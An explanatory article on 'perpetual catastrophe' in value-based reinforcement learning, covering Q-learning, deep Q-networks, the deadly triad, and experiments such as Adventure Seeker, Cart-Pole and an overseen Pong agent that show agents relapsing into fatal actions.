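# Perpetual catastrophe in value-based reinforcement learning: why agents repeat fatal actions

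## How value learning works and what counts as a catastrophe

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents suffer from perpetual catastrophe, in which they repeatedly enter a fatal state, learn to avoid it, behave safely for a while and then return to it, for as long as training continues. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) described this pattern in deep Q-networks, a widely used kind of agent built on a neural network, in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They named it after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who must roll the same boulder uphill for ever. They worried that a self-driving car with this flaw would have to hit pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them.

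### States, rewards and the Q-function

Theorists model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state (such as the positions of a car and everything around it), picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, where rewards stop and the agent starts again. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

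The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 1 point per step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

Discounting also determines how much an agent loses by dying. If a game gives only positive rewards and the designer adds no penalty for death, the agent loses only the discounted reward it would have gone on to collect. If jumping off a cliff earns 20 points, the agent with γ = 0.9 should jump, while the agent with γ = 0.99 should stay where it is.

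The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew it exactly could follow the best policy by always taking the action with the highest Q-value, which is called the greedy policy (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017, *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*). The Q-function also satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state.

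Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns that equation into a learning rule. The agent starts from arbitrary estimates and after each step moves one of them a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action just taken, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

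Suppose a car is approaching a crossing, with discount factor γ = 0.9 and learning rate α = 0.1, and its estimate for driving on is 5. It drives on, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 8. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, the error is 3.2, and the estimate rises to 5.32. The next time, a pedestrian steps out and the car hits them. The collision gives no reward and ends the episode, so the target is 0 and the estimate falls to 4.79. A second collision lowers it to 4.31. If the estimate for braking is 4.5, braking becomes the greedy action only after the second collision.

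Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, states on the way to the crossing inherit the value of braking there, 4.5, as if the agent were certain to choose the best action once it arrives. As long as one good action remains, Q-learning doesn't pass the low value of the fatal action back to earlier states, so a state one wrong move away from disaster can still have a high value.

### What a table guarantees

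The simplest way to store the estimates is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. An update changes only one entry. If the car now brakes at that crossing for a million episodes, the entry for driving on will still be 4.31.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a convergence theorem for value estimates stored in a table, assuming a finite set of states and actions, discounting, and bounded rewards. If the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 every estimate converges to its true optimal value. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, over successive visits to a pair, meet the step-size conditions. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die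 away. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the step-size conditions already imply infinitely many visits, since the step sizes for a pair visited only finitely often can't add up to infinity.

The agent has to keep trying different actions because its value estimates can be wrong. Suppose the two collisions were bad luck and driving on is really worth 6. A purely greedy agent would always brake and never find out. The usual solution is epsilon-greedy action selection, in which the agent picks a random action on a small fraction epsilon of its steps and acts greedily on the rest.

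But "every state and action" includes driving at the pedestrian. The theorem describes what the estimates converge to and does not limit the number of collisions along the way. Lipton and colleagues write that tabular agents do not suffer from the Sisyphean curse, because they never forget what they have learned and will eventually reach an optimal policy. Given the conditions above, this is right about the estimates, but it does not guarantee that an agent will avoid collisions while it still explores.

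### Shared values and the deep Q-network

Tables become useless when the states are camera images or game screens, because the agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that computes all the values from a shared set of adjustable numbers called weights. The advantage is that what the agent learns on one screen carries over to similar screens. Because the weights are shared, every update also changes many values at once.

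van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use a classic example that strips this down to a single weight w, with one state valued at w and another at 2w. If w is 10, the values are 10 and 20. Raise the first by 1 and the second goes up by 2, though nothing has happened there. Real networks couple their states far less crudely. Still, nothing holds the value of an unvisited action in place. In a table, an action that the agent has stopped trying keeps its last estimate. In a network that estimate can drift, upwards as well as down, while the agent is busy elsewhere.

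The deep Q-network, or DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the best-known version in 2015 and trained it to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. According to Roderick and colleagues, who rebuilt it, the network takes in the last four frames the agent has seen and outputs a value for each action, and the agent chooses among the actions epsilon-greedily.

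The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state, and whether the episode ended) in a replay buffer, which holds a large but limited amount of recent experience. Every four steps, it draws a random batch from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimates and targets. Random draws keep the network from training on long runs of nearly identical game frames.

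The last component is the target network, an older copy of the weights. The program uses it to compute the targets and refreshes it only at intervals. Without it, each adjustment to the estimates would also shift the targets they are trained to match.

### Catastrophes, danger states and dead-ends

A catastrophe state is one that people have designated as unacceptable and that a good policy visits rarely or never. The reward need not reflect this designation. Lipton and colleagues use a narrower notion, the avoidable catastrophe, which is a state that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should never visit. They do not require a list of such states in advance, only a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, such as an impact sensor on a car.

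A danger state is one from which the agent can reach a catastrophe state in a few steps. Distance is measured in steps along possible trajectories, not by how close things look. A car heading towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead is therefore closer to catastrophe than one passing a metre from a pedestrian behind a concrete barrier. Lipton and colleagues also describe danger informally as the likelihood of a catastrophe within a short number of steps. That likelihood depends on the policy, since the same stretch of road is riskier for an agent that swerves at random. Reachability doesn't depend on the policy, but likelihood has the advantage that a program can estimate it from data. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from experience collected throughout training, which combines many different policies.

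Dead-ends are a separate idea. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead-end as a state from which every trajectory reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1 in a finite number of steps. The paper assumes that the environment signals the undesired terminal state when the agent enters it, but does not assume any signal for the dead-end, which the agent may enter long before.

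*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of a dead-end to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. It sets the reward to −1 for any transition into a bad outcome and to 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The optimal Q-value of a treatment is then minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after it, and a state is a dead-end exactly when its optimal value is −1.

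The car example shows the difference between a danger state, a dead-end and a catastrophe. At 50 km/h, with hard braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 14 metres to stop. With a pedestrian in the road 30 metres ahead, it is in a danger state, and braking can still prevent a collision. At 10 metres, with no room to swerve, it is in a dead-end, although the sensor has registered nothing. The impact is the catastrophe, and the agent can prevent it only by acting before the dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues make the same point in their sepsis paper with a toy navigation task, where an agent looks for a "life gate" and can stray into dead-ends that lead only to a "death gate". The states next to a dead-end may be the most critical ones to flag, because they may be the last chance to act.

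Lipton and colleagues go further and assume that good policies never come within a few steps of an avoidable catastrophe. In their view, a self-driving car should never be a split-second decision away from killing someone. This seems right for a car heading towards a person in the road but too strong as a general claim about driving, because cars routinely pass within a metre or two of people on the pavement and could hit them with one turn of the wheel. Those situations count as danger states under the reachability test, and almost any useful route through a city includes them.

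Lipton and colleagues set aside the case of gold at the edge of a cliff. On firm ground in still air, an agent following the best policy walks to the edge and takes the gold without ever falling, though it has to enter danger to do so. In a gusty wind, the fall is no longer strictly avoidable either, because the best policy may accept some risk of it. If the gold is worth 100, a fall is worth −1,000 and staying at home is worth 0, an agent that maximises expected reward should go for the gold whenever the chance of falling is below one in eleven. Someone who labels the fall a catastrophe may well disagree with that choice, but their objection is then to the reward function. A penalty for entering danger states could also keep the agent away from gold it ought to collect.

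### Failures that look similar

Agents die for many reasons, and counting deaths does not distinguish between them. The simplest reason is ignorance, since an agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell that a state is fatal until it has been there. Lipton and colleagues accept that preventing every catastrophic mistake would take extensive knowledge of the environment. They report that DQNs may go through thousands of catastrophes even in toy environments before learning to avoid them. This is slow learning, whereas perpetual catastrophe requires an agent to return to fatal states after it has learned to avoid them.

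Random exploration can kill an agent even when its values are correct. The standard illustration is a grid with a cliff along one side, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs right along the edge. With epsilon at 0.1 and four possible moves, the agent accidentally steps off on 2.5% of its steps there, so ten steps along the edge carry about a 22% chance of a fall. More training does not reduce this death rate while epsilon is fixed, so it can look like perpetual catastrophe. Switching off exploration distinguishes the two, because an agent with correct values then stops falling, whereas in perpetual catastrophe the greedy policy itself goes over the edge.

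Losing a life can be part of the best policy if it raises the score enough. Roderick and colleagues found it difficult to imagine an Atari game where this would be true, but Seaquest, a submarine game, may be one. When Lipton and colleagues tested their remedy on it, the modified agents scored much higher than ordinary DQNs while losing lives at a similar rate. They suggest that these agents may have found a strong incentive to trade lives for points. If so, the deaths are not the result of forgetting, and they are not avoidable catastrophes, because the best policy under that reward includes them. An agent's return falls when it relapses into an old mistake but rises when it trades lives for points, so the score can be used to distinguish the two cases.

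The programmer also partly determines how bad death looks to the agent. Mnih and colleagues treated each lost life as the end of an episode during training, so the agent learned to expect no further reward after it. Roderick and colleagues compared training with and without this rule and found that it made early learning much faster in Breakout and gave better scores throughout training in Seaquest.

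Theorists have worried longest about divergence. The one-weight example shows how it can arise. Suppose the state valued at w always leads to the state valued at 2w, and all rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. If w is 10, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, the target for the first state is 19.8 and the update raises w to 10.98. This raises the second state's value to 21.96, which makes the next target higher still. If the agent never updates the second state, w grows without limit. Divergence can occur when three things are combined: function approximation, targets built from the agent's own estimates (bootstrapping), and training on a different mix of states from the one the policy would produce (off-policy learning). Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still warns that it can make value estimates unbounded.

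The evidence is against blaming the triad for DQN's relapses, at least through divergence in the strict sense, even though DQN has all three ingredients. van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 configurations of DQN-like agents on 57 Atari games, three times each. No true value in their set-up could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning targets, estimates exceeded that limit in 61% of runs and often passed a million, but they typically came back down and never became unbounded. Target networks made such excursions much rarer. The runs lasted only about 20 million frames, so they provide little evidence about very long training.

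*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025), which builds on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, proves that when the value estimates are linear in the weights, the weights settle into a bounded region if the agent explores with a suitably smoothed version of epsilon-greedy choice. Estimates stored in a table converge to the optimal values, but the theorem allows the weights of a linear approximation to keep changing within the region, so the policy could keep changing with them.

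An agent's behaviour can deteriorate even while its value estimates improve. Roderick and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true values are 2 and 3. A network that estimates them at 0 and 1 underestimates both, but it correctly picks the second action. After more training, it estimates them at 2 and 1. The first estimate is now correct and the second is unchanged, but the agent wrongly picks the first action.

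## The experiments that showed agents returning to fatal states

To demonstrate the Sisyphean curse, Lipton and colleagues designed Adventure Seeker, a game simple enough to solve on paper. They then looked for the same behaviour in Cart-Pole, a standard test problem.

### Adventure Seeker

The player stands on a hill that slopes upwards to the right. The state is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. At every step the agent chooses left or right, which moves the player by 0.01, and the game then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the position. The reward for the step equals the player's position. A player who goes above 1 or below 0 falls, which ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward.

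The standard deviation of the noise equals the length of a move, so about one step in six takes the player in the opposite direction from the one the agent chose. This makes the last few hundredths of the hill dangerous. From 0.99, a move to the right lands on average at the edge, and half of these moves end in a fall. A move to the left lands on average at 0.98, and the player falls only if the noise pushes it right by more than two standard deviations.

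| Position | Chance of falling if the agent moves right | Chance of falling if the agent moves left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.003% | about 1 in a billion |

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, as in the original DQN. Staying at around position 0.95 indefinitely is then worth about 0.95 × 100 = 95, all of which the agent loses if it falls. At position 0.99, both moves earn the same immediate reward, because the reward depends on where the player stands before moving, so they differ only in the rewards that follow. Turning back is worth about 92 and going on about 45. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are about 9 and 5, so turning back is the better move under both discount factors.

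The best policy is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. By a rough calculation, again with a discount factor of 0.99, the best threshold is close to 0.95. Above that, the extra reward for height no longer makes up for the extra falls. Because the noise has no upper limit, an agent following this policy would still fall about once in 20,000 steps. With a threshold of 0.9, it would give up only about 5% of its reward and fall less than once in 100 million steps.

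Lipton and colleagues found that DQNs kept falling whether they learned from each step as it happened or from a replay buffer. The agents quickly learned a near-optimal threshold policy, but with more training they swung between a reasonable threshold policy and one that moved right in every state. All the networks soon reached a constant number of deaths per step that further training did not reduce.

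Always moving right is much worse than using a good threshold. Starting from the middle of the hill, a player that always moves right reaches the edge in about 50 steps and gets a discounted return of about 29, compared with about 86 under the best threshold policy. It also dies about 400 times as often per step, so nearly all the deaths must come from periods when the agent was moving right everywhere.

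Random exploration is unlikely to explain the falls. With epsilon at 0.1, an agent using the best threshold would fall perhaps ten times as often as it would without exploration, but still only about one-fortieth as often as an agent that always moves right.

### Oscillation or collapse

Lipton and colleagues described the failure differently in successive versions of their paper. In the March 2017 version, they wrote that the agent oscillates between the two policies. In the 2018 version, they wrote that it first learns a good policy and then collapses to always moving right, which they attributed to the shape of the reward.

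An agent that oscillates learns to avoid the edge, loses that ability and learns it again, which is perpetual catastrophe. Permanent collapse is a different failure, because the agent relapses only once. After that it falls about every 50 steps, so its recent experience contains many falls, and a lack of such examples can't explain why it keeps the bad policy.

The constant death rate fits both accounts, because the average across several networks can look flat if they switch back and forth at different times, and will also look flat if they have all collapsed and stayed that way. In the abstract of the 2018 version, Lipton and colleagues still write that agents periodically revisit catastrophic states, so they probably did not mean a permanent collapse. A record of one network's policy over time would settle the question, but their plots show only catastrophes and reward.

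### Cart-Pole

In Cart-Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. It can fail in four ways, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the screen. Each step of survival earns 1 point, so the reward does not rise as the agent nears failure, unlike in Adventure Seeker.

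The DQNs again reached a constant rate of catastrophes per step and typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes in total, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

This shows that the agents learned badly, but it is weaker evidence that they returned to mistakes they had already learned to avoid. Lipton and colleagues say which policies the agents moved between in Adventure Seeker, but not in Cart-Pole. A constant failure rate could come from networks that repeatedly learn to balance the pole and then forget how, or from networks that never learn to balance it well. The total also combines the four kinds of failure, so an agent that stopped dropping the pole to the left and began running off the right of the screen would add to the count without repeating an old mistake.

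### The expected-SARSA control

Some colleagues of Lipton and his co-authors suspected that the real cause was off-policy learning, one of the three ingredients of the deadly triad. To test this, Lipton and his co-authors also ran a version of DQN based on expected SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is actually following.

Expected SARSA's target averages the values of all the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one, whereas Q-learning's target uses only the value of the best next action. Suppose there are two actions, with values of 8 and 2, and epsilon is 0.1. The agent takes the better action 95% of the time, because it also picks that action in half of its random choices. Expected SARSA then values the next state at 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7, while Q-learning values it at 8.

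Replacing Q-learning's target with expected SARSA's did not solve the problem in either Adventure Seeker or Cart-Pole. This is evidence against the idea that Q-learning's optimistic target causes the failure, but a replay buffer supplies states that older policies visited, whichever target the agent uses. The online DQN had no buffer and also failed at Adventure Seeker, so old states aren't necessary for the failure. The cleanest test would be an expected-SARSA agent with no replay buffer, but Lipton and colleagues do not say whether theirs had one.

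### How strong the evidence is

The toy results come from five runs of a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Five runs are enough to show that the failure was not a fluke in this set-up, because if only half of such networks failed, the chance of all five failing would be about 3%. But we can infer little from these runs about how common the problem is with other networks and settings.

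Lipton and colleagues trained the networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, but their March 2017 text does not report the learning rate, buffer size or exploration schedule for the toy problems, any of which could have affected the results. For example, an agent with the best threshold in Adventure Seeker falls about once in 20,000 steps, so a buffer of 10,000 steps would often contain no falls, while a buffer of a million would contain about 50.

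The size of the network may matter too. In Adventure Seeker, the true value of moving right changes slowly near the threshold, then drops from about 94 at a position of 0.95 to about 15 at the very edge. A network of 128 units can represent that curve, but if training smooths out the drop, moving right at the edge will look much safer than it is.

Some evidence from Cart-Pole suggests that bigger networks help. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) recommend three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 100 units for problems of this kind. They report that much smaller networks can be harder to train and produce significantly worse policies. Lipton and colleagues did not show that their result holds for networks of this size on the toy problems.

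### Later tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Adventure Seeker, successful or not. The closest later experiments with value learners use Cart-Pole.

In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a fixed set of 20,000 Cart-Pole transitions collected with a random policy. The learner never added its own experience, so a long period of safe behaviour could not replace the failures in the data. They began with neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ), an ancestor of DQN. NFQ computes a target for every transition in the dataset, fits a network to those targets and repeats.

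They then removed possible sources of error one at a time. First, they replaced NFQ's bootstrapped targets with returns from runs of the current policy, simulated with a learned model of the cart and pole. Next, they replaced the learned model with the true equations of motion, which made the targets almost exact.

Each change made relapses rarer, but neither eliminated them. Wissmann and colleagues counted a policy as successful if it kept the pole up for at least 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. Even with the true equations, on average only 28 of 100 training rounds produced a successful policy. In one run, the policy succeeded from every starting state after round 18 but failed badly after round 19. These relapses occurred even though the reward fell before failure, as the pole tilted or the cart moved away from the centre.

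To investigate the drops, Wissmann and colleagues saved the targets from each of the first 20 rounds and trained 100 newly initialised networks on them. Networks trained on the same targets produced policies of very different quality, and their training and validation errors did not predict which policies would work.

One explanation for agents returning to fatal states is that the true Q-function has jumps. In Cart-Pole, a tiny difference in the starting angle can lead to a very different sequence of actions and therefore a very different return. A network tends to average over these jumps, so it can rank the worse action first, and several wrong actions in a row will drop the pole.

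Relapses can occur without data loss, but this doesn't rule out data loss as a cause in Adventure Seeker. The noise in Adventure Seeker smooths the Q-function, whereas Cart-Pole's equations are deterministic. Wissmann and colleagues found that adding random actions reduced the jumps in Cart-Pole but did not remove them. Their learner was also unreliable throughout training, while Lipton and colleagues' agents quickly found a good policy in Adventure Seeker and then lost it.

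Lange and colleagues observed a pattern closer to the one in Adventure Seeker when they trained a modernised NFQ on a physical cart and pole. The agent alternated between running an episode and training on a growing dataset of its experience. In all five runs, it began unlearning after about 200 episodes. The task was to swing the pole up and balance it, so losing control was not fatal, because the agent could swing the pole up again. They also recall that users of the original 2005 NFQ had to pick good controllers by hand from a sequence of policies of varying quality.

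According to Roderick and colleagues, DQN's developers (Mnih and colleagues) used a similar workaround for sudden drops in performance, saving the weights that had scored best in tests. This protects the agent that people eventually use, but a published best score can then hide relapses during training.

Roderick and colleagues describe how a DQN's average score in the Atari game Breakout can fall from over 400 to about 200 after another large batch of training. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks and loses a life by dropping the ball. A lower score could mean that the agent drops the ball more often or that it aims less well. Roderick and colleagues compared a good network with one that performed poorly late in training, and the two networks chose different actions in a situation where any move would still have left time to save the ball. The fall in score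 therefore shows instability, but it doesn't show that the agent had returned to fatal mistakes.

More direct evidence that continued learning causes relapses comes from A3C, though this agent learns probabilities for its actions directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer blocked actions designated as catastrophic while the agent learned to play Pong. The agent kept attempting those actions about once every hundred episodes.

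A3C samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned, so some of these attempts could have been due to chance. The experimenters tested this by varying the learning rate and whether the agent chose its actions at random. The attempts became less frequent only when they set the learning rate to zero, which stops the network from changing. In an ordinary A3C agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

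The result shows that the relapses depended on continued updates to the network. The experimenters took it as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on different data. But setting the learning rate to zero stops all updates, so the experiment can't distinguish forgetting from other ways an update might damage the policy.

Two studies from November 2026 test forgetting by changing the task during training. In one, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, a DQN learned three versions of Cart-Pole one after another, first Mars, then Jupiter, then Earth. Over 50 repetitions, it retained 98.7% of its earlier return on Mars, but its reliability across all three was only 45.9%. The study's own agent, which stores specialists for different physical conditions, reached 88.6%.

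*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in sequence. One of them, SAC, which learns Q-values and uses a replay buffer, kept its earlier skills as long as the buffer still held enough samples from the old tasks.

In both studies, the experimenters changed the data by changing the task, whereas in Adventure Seeker the task stays the same and the data change only because the agent behaves differently. The new results make it more plausible that a value network can lose a skill when the relevant experience disappears, but neither study tested whether an agent's own safe behaviour can cause that loss.

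## Forgetting: how safe behaviour removes the evidence of danger

Lipton and colleagues blame perpetual catastrophe on forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a fatal state stops collecting data about it, and further training on the remaining data can then undo the lesson. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A safe policy rarely or never visits fatal states.
2. Transitions into those states become a shrinking part of the data on which the network trains.
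3. With so little data to hold them in place, the network's estimates for fatal actions drift.
4. Eventually, a fatal action has the highest estimate in some state the agent reaches, and the agent takes it.

The deaths that follow put fatal transitions back into the data, so the agent learns to avoid the state again, and the loop restarts. This would explain why the failures recur instead of ending in lasting safety or permanent collapse. Lipton and colleagues expected the loop whether the agent learns from each step as it happens, from a buffer of recent steps, or from its whole history.

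### Why the values drift

Agents produce fewer examples of fatal actions as they learn to avoid them. In the Pong experiment from *Trial without Error*, about one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe while the human overseer was watching. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, after about 200,000 frames, the rate fell to around one in 100,000.

The drift comes from how a network updates its weights. A shortage of data about a state does not by itself change the estimate for it. Tables don't forget, and *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Bayesian learning, which updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, doesn't either.

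Suppose the agent trains on a transition x and finds an error δ between its estimate and its target. To a first approximation, the estimate for some other state and action y then changes by

α δ ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(y)

Here ∇Q(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the estimate at x. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This product is zero in a table, because different entries share no weights, but it is rarely zero in a network. Estimates for fatal actions therefore drift as long as the safe data still produce errors and the safe and fatal cases share weights.

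A model with two weights can show a relapse. Let the value of driving on at a clear crossing be w₁, and the value of driving on with a pedestrian in the road be w₁ + w₂. Braking has a fixed value of 4.5. After some collisions, the agent has learned w₁ = 8 and w₂ = −8, so driving at the pedestrian is worth 0 and the agent brakes. It now drives safely, gets better at the rest of the route and learns that driving on at a clear crossing is worth 13. With w₁ at 13 and w₂ still at −8, the value of driving at the pedestrian rises to 5, which is higher than the value of braking.

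The agent hits the pedestrian. The target is 0 and the error is −5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each weight falls by 0.5. The value of driving at the pedestrian drops to 4, so the agent brakes again. But more driving over clear crossings brings w₁ back up to 13, which raises that value to 4.5, the same as braking. The next small increase in w₁ causes another collision.

If the value of a clear crossing stayed at 13, the collisions would soon stop, because each one lowers w₂ a little further. The loop can go on forever only if something keeps disturbing the estimates for safe behaviour. In DQN, possible sources of disturbance include random batches, noisy outcomes and targets that move whenever the target network changes.

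The drift also has to go far enough in the right direction. Lipton and colleagues write that nothing prevents the policy from drifting back towards old mistakes, which is weaker than showing that something pushes it there. At position 0.99 in Adventure Seeker, the estimate for moving right would have to rise by about 47 points relative to the estimate for turning back. Small random errors are unlikely to cause such a large change, so forgetting alone doesn't seem to fully explain the falls in that game.

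While the estimates drift, the agent's score may look perfect. Sanati and colleagues argue for separating forgetting from performance because a learner can lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in performance. An agent that never goes near the cliff gets the same score whether or not its estimates still reflect that the cliff is fatal.

### How long the evidence lasts

Suppose an agent dies 1,000 times, spread evenly over its first million steps, and then never dies again. It trains on random batches of 32 transitions. The table compares a buffer that holds the latest million transitions with one that holds all of them.

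| Safe steps since the last death | Batches with a fatal transition, latest million | Batches with a fatal transition, full history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 47 |
| 900,000 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | none | 1 in 63 |
| 9 million | none | 1 in 310 |

The limited buffer loses its last fatal transition after a million safe steps. DQN updates its network once every four steps, so it draws each transition about eight times on average before discarding it. Once a fatal transition is discarded, it no longer directly influences training.

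Lipton and colleagues are right that fatal states come to make up a tiny share of the data, but an agent that keeps its full history continues to sample them. After nine million safe steps, 1,000 of the ten million transitions are fatal, and a batch includes one about once in 310 updates. Over the next 90 million steps, the agent would still draw fatal transitions about 18,000 times.

Whether the reminders are enough depends on how much each one changes the weights. Under a plain squared-error loss, the change is proportional to the error, so a fatal transition whose value is wrong by 50 has as much effect as 50 ordinary transitions with errors of 1, which partly makes up for its rarity. But DQN's developers clipped the error term to between −1 and 1, which Roderick and colleagues describe as a way to stop any one batch from changing the network drastically. With clipping, the fatal transition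 changes the weights no more than an ordinary one with an error of 1. Clipping could therefore make rare disasters easier to forget, even though it makes learning more stable in general. It can't fully explain the forgetting, since the update rule that Lipton and colleagues give doesn't include it.

The table also assumes that a safe agent never dies, but an agent that explores or acts in a noisy environment may still die. Under the best policy in Adventure Seeker, a buffer of a million transitions would hold about 50 falls, so roughly one batch in 600 would include one.

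An agent can begin to lose a skill while its buffer still holds plenty of relevant data. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the SAC agent trained for 500,000 steps on each parking task, with a buffer of a million transitions. Its success at the first task, perpendicular parking, began to fall at around step 1.25 million, when a quarter of the buffer still came from that task. If 25% can be too little, a share of 0.01% seems unlikely to offer much protection, although avoiding one fatal action may require far fewer examples than the whole skill of parking.

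### When success narrows the data

An experiment with a simulated pendulum provides some evidence that an agent's good behaviour can remove the data it needs. de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, trained an agent to swing a pendulum up and balance it with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The agent used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values. It explored less as training went on, and its buffer held only the last 50 episodes.

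After 100 episodes, the agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction, though it preferred one. By episode 390, it had practised that direction so much that it could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way. The two directions earn the same reward, so the preference could still flip, and when it did, the agent had to rely on estimates it had not trained for a long time. Around episode 500, after a few rapid flips, it could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

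To test whether narrow data were responsible, de Bruin and colleagues replaced some of the recorded transitions with artificial ones. These started from random states or used random actions, and a perfect model of the pendulum supplied the outcomes. Learning became much more stable, especially with small buffers. The experimenters changed what went into the buffer but not the learning algorithm, so this result is better evidence for the link between data and relapse than a correlation would be.

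However, the result did not carry over to DQN. When they ran it on the same pendulum, with the motor's range divided into 15 settings, the more varied data seemed to make it perform worse. They suggest that DQN needs accurate values only where they affect the choice of action, and that learning the rest takes up time and network capacity. The experiment also doesn't test how agents learn about fatal actions, because dropping the pendulum isn't fatal.

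Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, found a similar problem in a value learner. They trained DQN-like agents on Cart-Pole with no replay buffer, at several learning rates from 0.001 to 0.000001. None of them learned a consistently good policy and kept it. The same kind of agent had no trouble with Catcher, a game about catching falling fruit.

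One explanation is that good play in Cart-Pole keeps the pole nearly upright, so the agent may overwrite what it learned about badly tilted poles. One wrong move can then take it into states it no longer handles well, and training on the resulting failures can upset the policy further. In Catcher, by contrast, the fruit falls from random places, so even an expert keeps visiting most of the game's states.

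Kaplanis and colleagues then linked each weight to a chain of hidden variables, each slower to change than the one before, which pulled the weight back towards its older values. Still without a replay buffer, the modified agent learned Cart-Pole perfectly in most runs. The benefit probably came from remembering old weights and not just from learning more slowly, since lower learning rates alone had not worked. But a weight that resists change also resists harmful updates that have nothing to do with missing data. There were only three runs per agent, and in early tests on Atari games the modified agents struggled to match ordinary ones.

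### The Pong experiment

The Pong experiment in *Trial without Error*, by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, is the best test of whether continued learning makes an agent return to an action it has learned to avoid. They defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. This is harmless in ordinary Pong, so the agent's only reason to avoid it was the penalty they added.

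The penalty was 46 points larger than the best return the agents achieved, so they could not have been sensibly accepting catastrophes to earn more points. A person blocked catastrophic actions for the first four and a half hours, then a classifier trained on that person's decisions took over. The agent received the penalty for each blocked attempt.

These are the trained agent's attempts per episode with learning on and off, with standard errors in brackets:

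| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from its probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

With learning off, the sampling agent still made an attempt about once in 330 episodes, presumably by chance. With learning on, it made one about once in 80. The difference is only about two standard errors, so the top row alone is modest evidence that learning increases attempts.

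The second row is stronger but puzzling. With learning on, the attempts became more than six times as frequent without the randomness, when they should have become less frequent if unlucky sampling were the main problem.

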